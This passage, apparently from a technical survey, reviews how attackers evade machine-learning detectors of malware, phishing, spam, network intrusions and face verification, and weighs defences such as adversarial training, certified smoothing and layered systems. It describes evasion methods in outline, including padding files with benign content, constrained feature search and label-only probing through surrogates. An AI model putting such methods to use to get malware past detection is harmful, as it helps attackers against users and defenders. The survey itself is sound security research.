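| Windows files | Header fields, unused space and added content; working code is harder to change | The program's behaviour | Content that never runs will not affect the score | Suciu and colleagues evaded a large-scale model with 71% of 400 files that it had caught |
| Android apps | Added code and declarations; removal is riskier | The app's functions | Benign features are evidence against malice | McFadden and colleagues evaded detectors in 78.8% of attempts, seeing only labels |
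| PDFs | Content and structure that viewers ignore | The malicious effect when someone opens the file | The detector and the viewer read the file alike | Šrndić and Laskov lowered PDFrate's median score from almost 100% to about 33% |
| Phishing pages | The whole page, including its images | A convincing imitation that still collects passwords | Software will recognise a logo whenever a person does | Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 altered pages among 4,600 in a commercial review queue |
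| Spam | Wording and layout | A message the recipient understands | Words from legitimate mail indicate legitimate mail | Lowd and Meek got half of the blocked spam through with between 9 and 149 added words |
| Network traffic | The sender's own packets and their timing, but not the replies | The protocol and the effect of the attack | Features can be judged separately, and laboratory traffic resembles real traffic | Palo Alto Networks evaded a deep-learning detector of malware's control traffic |
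| Face verification | Appearance, and sometimes the image or video itself | A match with the identity being claimed | The camera sees the live face of the right person | ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in half a year |

The requirement in the "stay intact" column has the most influence on what a successful attack looks like. A malicious program must still run, but the computer ignores much of the file, so an attacker can make large changes that nobody sees. A phishing page must still convince a person, but people tolerate a blurred logo or a cropped picture, so the changes can be visible and crude.

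Defenders can also compare how a detector processes an input with how the receiving person or program does. For a PDF, they can check whether the detector parses the file as a viewer would. For a phishing page, they can check whether the detector analyzes the same content that a visitor sees. Spam is harder because adding ordinary words does bring a message's vocabulary closer to that of legitimate mail, and the recipient ignores the extra words.

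Several weaknesses appear in more than one row of the table. Added content misled detectors for Windows files, Android apps, PDFs and spam because they accepted evidence of harmlessness that anyone could copy. The table does not list added content under network traffic or face verification, where attackers have less freedom to add things without changing something else.

### Linked features in network traffic

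Network detectors often read a summary of each connection instead of its contents. The summary might include the number of packets n, the total number of bytes B and the average packet size m. These numbers are not independent, because

B = n × m

Suppose a malicious connection has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, for an average of 500 bytes per packet. An attack designed for images would treat these three numbers as independent, like pixels. If lowering the average reduced the malware score, the attack might change the average to 400 and leave the other two numbers alone. No connection can have those values, because 10 packets averaging 400 bytes contain only 4,000 bytes. Keeping the total at 5,000 would take 12.5 packets, which is also impossible.

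A real connection could have an average of 400 with 20 packets and 8,000 bytes. But then the packet count has doubled and the total has risen by 3,000, and the detector may treat either change as suspicious. Other features could change too, such as the duration of the connection or the number of packets per second. The attacker's problem is to find a summary x′ for which

f(x′) < t and x′ satisfies every rule in C

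where f is the detector's score, t is the threshold and C is the set of rules linking the features. Some rules come from arithmetic, like the one above. Others come from the protocol: a connection that doesn't use TCP, for example, can't have a count of TCP flags.

These links between features weaken the argument that many tiny changes can add up to a large drop in the linear detector's score. That argument assumed the attacker could move every feature in whichever direction lowered the score. If changing one feature also changes others, some will move the wrong way, and the calculated drop becomes an upper limit that the attacker may not reach.

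Vassilev and colleagues describe two methods that account for dependencies between features. One of them, FENCE, is a general framework for white-box evasion that follows the gradient while respecting linear and statistical dependencies. A linear dependency might require total bytes to equal bytes sent plus bytes received, and average packet size is an example of a statistical dependency. FENCE was applied to detectors of malicious domains and malicious network traffic.

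Sheatsley and colleagues instead learned the rules from data and expressed them in formal logic. Their method computes an adversarial input, then projects it onto the set of inputs that obey the rules. They tested it on network intrusion detectors and phishing classifiers. Both teams observed that attacks designed for continuous data such as images can't be transferred directly, because they produce inputs that could not exist.

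As with programs, evasion rates measured only on feature lists may therefore be too high. But the attacker can include the links in the search, so the links do not make a detector safe.

Obeying the rules also doesn't prove that the traffic could be sent. Pierazzi and colleagues' conditions apply to real objects rather than lists of consistent numbers, and the attacker doesn't choose how the server replies or how many routers lie between the two machines. Rules learned from data can also exclude traffic that could be sent. For example, a method that learned from the Heartbleed recordings described earlier might produce a rule that the attack has to leave the connection open, which would exclude the variation that fooled the classifier.

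For these reasons, the strongest test is to generate the traffic, send it through a real network and let the detector compute its own features. Sending the traffic also shows whether the attack still achieves its purpose, which cannot be calculated from a summary of the traffic.

### Face verification

Face verification checks whether the person in front of a camera is who they claim to be, usually by comparing a new image with a photograph on record or on an identity document. The score normally measures how well the two faces match, so an impostor has to raise it, whereas an attacker evading a malware detector has to lower the detector's score. The two cases are equivalent if "impostor" is treated as the malicious class and a good match as a low malware score.

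Setting the threshold involves a similar trade-off here. A system that demands a very close match rejects genuine users whose appearance or lighting has changed. Relaxing the requirement lets more of them in but also makes it easier for an impostor to get through, just as a high alarm threshold makes it easier for malware to escape detection. False alarms are harmful here too, because the person wrongly refused may be waiting for unemployment benefit.

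An attacker who can supply a photograph or video has much more control than one who must stand in front of a camera. The person at the camera can't choose the value of each pixel, and the attack has to work despite changes in angle and light. Researchers have nevertheless designed printed glasses frames that made face-recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else, as Vassilev and colleagues describe.

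In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks that several state workforce agencies used. To claim unemployment benefits expanded during the COVID-19 pandemic, people wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented pictures and videos of somebody else. Most of these methods need no knowledge of the classifier's weights. A video of the right person contains the features that a face matcher uses, so the weakness in that case is the assumption that a live person is in front of the camera.

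The figure shows that attackers considered the checks worth attacking, but it does not give a success rate, because ID.me counted only the attempts it detected. The phishing study had a similar limitation.

In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man got fake driving licences verified through ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud, and wore various wigs to evade the face-recognition system. Vassilev and colleagues classify the case as evasion. But if the licences showed his own face, the system matched his face to them correctly, and the mistake was trusting the licences. A better face matcher might then have made little difference.

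Vulnerabilities of this kind are starting to get ordinary entries in the public register of software flaws. MITRE's observed example for CWE-1039 is CVE-2025-26644, a flaw in Windows Hello, which lets people sign in to Windows computers with their face or fingerprint. The feature accepted altered inputs, so attackers could pass as someone else. The example comes from biometrics, although researchers have published far more evasions of malware detectors. One possible reason is that signing in as the wrong person looks like a conventional security failure, whereas vendors can treat a missed malware sample as an ordinary detection error and correct it in the next update.

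### Why success rates cannot be ranked across tasks

The figures in the last column of the task table can't be used to rank the tasks, so 78.8% for Android and 71% for Windows don't show that Android detectors do worse. Of the files the Windows model caught in their original form, 71% escaped once altered by an attacker who knew the whole model. The Android attacker saw only labels and could make many attempts in preparation. The phishing figure is the share of altered pages in a queue, and the PDF figure is a score, so neither is a success rate.

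Reported success rates can differ even for the same attack on the same product. For the Cylance bypass, CERT/CC reports one rate from the researchers and another from the company, 35 percentage points apart. The malware included well-known families such as Dridex and Zeus, and the choice of files could easily account for much of the difference. This gap is larger than many of the differences between tasks that people might want to interpret.

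Different thresholds also make results hard to compare across tasks. Lowd and Meek's spam filters ran at a far higher false-positive rate than a malware product could tolerate. A fair comparison would set each detector to the false-positive rate its users can accept. Those rates differ between tasks, so using the same rate for every task would be unrealistic for at least one of them.

The amount of effort also lacks a common measure. Ten thousand added bytes can't be converted into twenty words or a printed pair of glasses. Even query counts aren't always comparable. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while Lowd and Meek's spammer needed more than 60,000 test messages but could spread that effort over millions of deliveries.

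Finally, the harm from one success depends on what it gives the attacker. One spam message that gets through is a nuisance, while one false face match may open an account. Suppose an impostor succeeds in 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent. After 100 attempts the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A lockout after five failed attempts would reduce the attacker's overall chance of success to about 5% without improving the classifier. Whether the 1% success rate per attempt is acceptable therefore depends almost entirely on how many attempts the surrounding software allows, even though the rate looks excellent compared with the malware results.

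Comparisons within a task are more informative when researchers hold the other conditions constant, because they can then show that one design is harder to evade than another under the stated limits. Suciu and colleagues used the same kinds of additions against three versions of MalConv, and Herzog and colleagues ran the same five attacks against every Android detector they tested. Across tasks, the attacker's cost for each useful success would be a better measure than the percentage of inputs that get through. Dalvi and colleagues included the spammer's costs in their model in 2004, but most later studies report only how often the attack worked.

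## Defences and what they cost

Monotone classifiers such as MalSets are built so that adding content cannot help an attacker. Most other defences keep an ordinary classifier and change its training, its voting scheme or the software around it. Their reported benefits depend heavily on how they are tested, and a careless test can make an ineffective defence appear to work very well.

### Measuring robustness

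A fair test compares how much malware a detector catches before and after an attack, at the same false-positive rate. Suppose a detector's logits form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for benign files and 5 for malicious ones, and an attack lowers every malicious file's logit by 2. The table shows this detector at two thresholds.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Unaltered malware caught | Altered malware caught | False alarms per 80,000 benign files |
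|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.956 | 0.1% | 97% | 46% | 80 |
| 0.886 | 2% | 99.8% | 83% | about 1,600 |

Lowering the threshold cuts the share of altered malware that escapes detection from 54% to 17% without changing the classifier. If a researcher tested the original detector at the higher threshold and a "hardened" one at the lower, they would credit the defence with an improvement that came from the threshold. Researchers can avoid this error by setting each detector's threshold separately so that all have the same false-positive rate.

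Attack success rates also need care when comparing detectors. Researchers usually count only the malware that a detector caught before the attack, so two detectors may be tested on different files. Li and colleagues, who tested defences for a detector that adapts to drift, attacked only files that all nine of their models had caught. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves only the malware that is easiest to detect. In one month, at the strictest threshold, only 54 files qualified.

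A test must also state which changes the attacker may make, how many, and what feedback the attacker gets from the detector. One model in that study let through 3.2% of malware when the attacker could change each input value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and 75.9% when the limit was 8.

Finally, the attack has to suit the defence. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that researchers have broken many defences for other kinds of classifier. They defeated six of the nine accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 months before it took place, and thirteen other defences shortly afterwards.

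The results in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) show how a weaker test can make a defence look stronger than it is. The defended classifier takes a vote across 50 randomly altered copies of a file's features. In the hardest test, it caught 99.6% of the malware, compared with 84.1% for an undefended classifier. But that test combined random noise, similar to the noise used in training, with automatic rewriting of the programs that was not tailored to the classifier. After the rewriting alone, the undefended classifier still caught 99.8%, so nearly all the difference came from the noise. As explained earlier, random noise is a poor test of resistance to deliberate changes.

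### Adversarial training

McFadden and colleagues give the usual objective of adversarial training, in which a classifier also learns from correctly labelled altered malware:

minimise over φ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ the largest L(f_φ(x′), y) over all x′ in Δ(x) ]

Here f_φ is a classifier with weights φ, and the loss L is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may produce. The inner part searches for the version with the highest loss, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

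Nobody can search every possible alteration of a program, so developers run an attack and train the classifier on the altered programs it finds. The classifier isn't trained on changes that the attack misses, or on any outside Δ, the set of changes the training objective covers.

McFadden and colleagues measured both problems on seven Android detectors. They used two attacks that add pieces of benign code to malware. REPLICANT learns by trial and error which pieces to add, while an older attack called APG always picks the piece that seems to help most. Over 15 rounds, they ran one of the attacks against the current detector, using full knowledge of it, and retrained the detector on the results. The table shows the average share of malware that evaded the finished detectors.

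| Attack used in training | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

APG evaded a random forest trained against it only 7.8% of the time, but REPLICANT evaded the same model 77.4% of the time. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. APG tends to choose the same few additions, whereas REPLICANT produces many different versions of each app while it is learning.

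Training against REPLICANT reduced the average F1 on unaltered apps in the first month from 0.804 to 0.748. The drop varied widely between detectors. A linear detector designed to spread its weights evenly fell from 0.787 to 0.608, while DeepDrebin improved slightly. Most of the extra computing happens before deployment, because each round trains a new attacker and the attacker's training budget doubles every five rounds.

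The gain disappeared when the attacker could make changes that the detectors had not seen in training. In another experiment, the researchers trained the detectors using only half of the available code pieces. REPLICANT evaded them 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use all the pieces. The added pieces were the same general kind as those used in training, all taken from benign apps, so the protection was narrow even within one method of attack.

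Developers can repeat adversarial training as apps change. Monthly updates with ordinary labelled apps undid some of the hardening, and a label-only attack then succeeded 20.6% of the time. Adding newly altered malware to each update cut that to 0.8% and barely lowered the average F1 over three years, from 0.498 to 0.490. However, the attacks stayed fixed throughout. A real attacker could learn from the updated detector and would probably succeed more often.

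### Training borrowed from image recognition

Li and colleagues tested adversarial training on a detector that turns each Windows program into an image. Every month the detector learns from 500 newly labelled files and a fixed set of older ones to keep up with drift. They compared nine configurations over five monthly updates, testing each on the following month's files from August to December 2024. One had no defence. Six used images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in image research, which changes every pixel a little. The other two used real programs altered by the MalGuise attack.

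The table gives average results for five of the nine. The "small" attacks could change each pixel by up to 2 steps out of 255, and the "large" attacks by up to 8.

| Training | Evasion, small PGD | Evasion, large PGD | Evasion, MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small PGD | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
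| Large PGD | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, recent files | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, recent and older files | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training on altered images protected against altered images but gave no consistent protection against altered programs. The small differences in the MalGuise column for the PGD-trained models mean little, because the results varied widely from month to month. Li and colleagues explain that PGD makes tiny changes across the whole image, while MalGuise changes a few places in a file. The altered images probably don't correspond to working programs, so a developer who trains only on them may be defending against an attack that doesn't exist outside the laboratory.

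The model with the lowest evasion rate against MalGuise missed more than two thirds of unaltered malware. If the evasion rates held for all the malware each model could catch, this model would catch about 30% of the files altered by MalGuise, compared with about 66% for the model trained on altered recent files and 61% for the undefended model. The model with the lowest evasion rate also took 77 times as long to update as the undefended model, mainly because the researchers had to run MalGuise on all the older malware.

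Training on recent files is clearly the better of the two, since it takes only about half an hour more per month and barely reduces detection. But its benefit is modest, and MalGuise was not a severe test of this detector, though it evaded a MalConv model more than 90% of the time.

### When altered malware gets the wrong label

Adversarial training also requires correct labels. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) studied what happens when altered malware fools the classifier that labels the training data and is added to that data as "benign".

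Researchers used five existing tools to alter Windows malware and published two collections, one of 44,347 files sorted by malware family and one of 33,596 sorted by type. They then trained tree-based classifiers on ordinary EMBER features, adding varying numbers of altered files to the training data. Without any altered files in training, the classifiers labelled 26.1% of the altered files in the family collection and 72.9% of those in the type collection as benign.

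Adding correctly labelled files reduced evasion in both collections. It barely changed performance on unaltered files, with F1 in the family collection staying at about 0.996. In the family collection, evasion generally still fell when one in ten of the added files had the wrong label, but it rose when one in five did.

When all the added files were mislabelled, they raised evasion from 26.1% to 92.8% while making up only 0.5% of the family training data. F1 on the ordinary test files stayed at 0.9960, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the increase in evasion.

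The extra data adds little to training time and does not slow the classifier in use. Producing good altered files is harder. One tool returned the same file for different inputs nearly 2,500 times, and the researchers discovered this only after the training experiments. They also did not check whether the altered programs still worked.

The improvement may not extend to attacks by other tools, because the same tools altered the files for both training and testing. The family collection also lacks variety. A classifier trained on its ordinary files detected only 27.5% of the malware in the other collection, which makes its F1 of 0.996 much less impressive.

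Košťál and Jureček report evasion rates of 98.4% and 92.2% for the dataset, which are the shares of malware originally caught by a standard EMBER classifier that evaded it after alteration. These rates depend on a threshold of 0.871, which Anderson and Roth chose for an earlier version of the classifier and nobody rechecked for the newer one. The newer version's false-positive rate at this threshold may be different, so the two percentages are hard to compare with results from other studies.

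### Certified smoothing

Certified defences are meant to avoid the contest between attacks and defences by providing a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's verdict. Huang and colleagues built one for the MalConv network. Their method makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes at random from each, and takes a vote among the network's verdicts on the copies. They train the network on files with similar deletions, because one trained only on intact files would classify such fragments poorly.

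Let p be the probability of deleting each byte and μ the share of copies that the network calls malicious. An attacker who inserts, removes or replaces r bytes can affect a copy only if at least one of those bytes would have survived the deletions. The chance that none survives is pʳ, so the attack can lower the malicious share by at most 1 − pʳ. With an ordinary majority vote, the verdict is safe if

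μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2

If the method deletes 99.5% of bytes and the classifier labels every copy malicious, the guarantee covers 138 changed bytes. If the classifier labels 90% of the copies malicious, the guarantee covers 101. The method estimates this share, μ, from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability.

A larger guarantee therefore requires deleting more of the file, which leaves the network less information for classifying it. The table shows this trade-off for one collection from public sources and another from VirusTotal.

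| Collection | Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | None | 98.9% | None |
| Public | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Public | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Public | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VirusTotal | None | 98.9% | None |
| VirusTotal | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VirusTotal | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

A guarantee of 68 bytes lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on the public collection but by 12 points on the VirusTotal collection, a drop that would be too large for most products. These figures also combine missed malware and false alarms, so they don't show how much malware the smoothed detector would catch at a fixed false-positive rate.

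Developers can strengthen the guarantee for malicious files by changing how many votes each verdict needs. On the public collection, this raised the median guarantee for those files to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy. Certifying a file takes on the order of 1,000 runs of the network, although each run is shorter than usual because most of the file's bytes have been removed.

A guarantee of this size has some value. Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches from a widely used set of malware signatures depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could escape most of those signatures with small edits. Smoothing also helped beyond the proven limit, making the network harder to evade in four of six published attacks.

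But attackers aren't limited to changing 137 bytes, which is about 0.06% of a typical file in the public collection. The 2018 attacks on MalConv added as many as 10,000 bytes, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks make millions of edits. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) raises the same objection and names three attacks that can get past the defence with larger edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) improves the guarantees by varying the deletion rate with the length of the input, but reports its results on language tasks, not malware.

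It also matters what the guarantee describes. Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers changes to the bytes of a real file. Giri and colleagues instead certify a list of EMBER features, using the formula

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the amount of noise, p is a cautious estimate of the majority's share of the votes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. In their example, σ is 0.3 and p is 0.78, so no change smaller than 0.23 should alter the verdict. One of the EMBER features is the file's size in bytes. Unless the features have been rescaled, adding a single byte already exceeds that distance.

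The formula may not apply to Giri and colleagues' method. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives the formula for the standard method, which adds random noise to every input value. Giri and colleagues add noise to only some features and set others to zero, and they do not show that the formula still holds.

### Layered detectors

A product can also combine several kinds of detector, so an attacker must get past all of them. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer system, described in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. The first layer uses signatures and a list of known harmless files. A tree-based classifier then analyses EMBER features, and a neural network analyses a report of what the program does in an emulator (software that imitates Windows).

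The comparison covered 37 versions at a false-positive rate of about 1%. In the standard version, the emulator runs every file that the earlier layers have neither blocked nor recognised as known and harmless. In the other versions, the tree-based classifier clears files with very low scores and sends only the uncertain ones to the emulator, much as a product might refer them to a human.

The standard version resisted attacks best in almost every test, but took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. Benign files cause most of the delay because they usually go through every layer. Emulation takes about 8.1 seconds per file, so 80,000 benign files would take one emulator seven and a half days. One of the fastest versions still caught about 96% of unaltered malware, but it was less secure because attackers could avoid the emulator by getting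 a low enough score from the tree-based classifier.

In the standard version, the signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Part of the protection may have been accidental, since some content the attacks took from benign programs matched a signature. An attacker who knows the signatures can choose content that doesn't match them.

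The third layer contributed much less. In the version that trained fastest, the layer's network learned from only 3,373 reports and stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two layers. Even failed attacks slowed the detectors because they sent more files to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could deliberately overload the emulator, much like flooding a human review queue.

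The system is probably less robust than measured. The researchers designed their attacks against the first two layers or substitutes for them, then tried the finished files on the whole system. They did not attack the behaviour network directly or adjust the files using the full system's output. They also left out files that the system could not process, which a real product would have to handle. A false-positive rate of 1% is also ten times the maximum that Nguyen and colleagues would accept in a product.

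### Withholding scores

Withholding scores is the defence with the fewest drawbacks. It doesn't change any verdict or slow the detector down, and the vendor's own analysts can still see the scores. It is meant to stop an attacker from learning whether each change to an input helped, which the scores in Proofpoint's message headers could have revealed.

REPLICANT shows that withholding the target's scores may achieve little. With labels alone, its attack had a 78.8% success rate and averaged 7.4 submissions per app, with a limit of 20. When the attacker's surrogate had the same design and features as the target, success rose to 96.6% and the average fell to 3.6 submissions. REPLICANT does not compare the same attack with and without the target's scores, so it can't show how much extra work withholding them causes.

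Limiting repeated submissions might help more. McFadden and colleagues also altered apps until they fooled the surrogate, then tried them on the target without further changes, and only 43.3% evaded it. The attack that could adapt to the target's labels exceeded this rate within three submissions on average, so a useful limit would have to be very strict. It would also have to apply across accounts, since an attacker could otherwise open new ones.

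Neither measure helps if the attacker obtains a copy of the classifier. Some vendors install classifiers on customers' computers, and Ponte and colleagues consider it plausible that an attacker could extract one. The attacker could then calculate scores as many times as necessary without sending the vendor any files.
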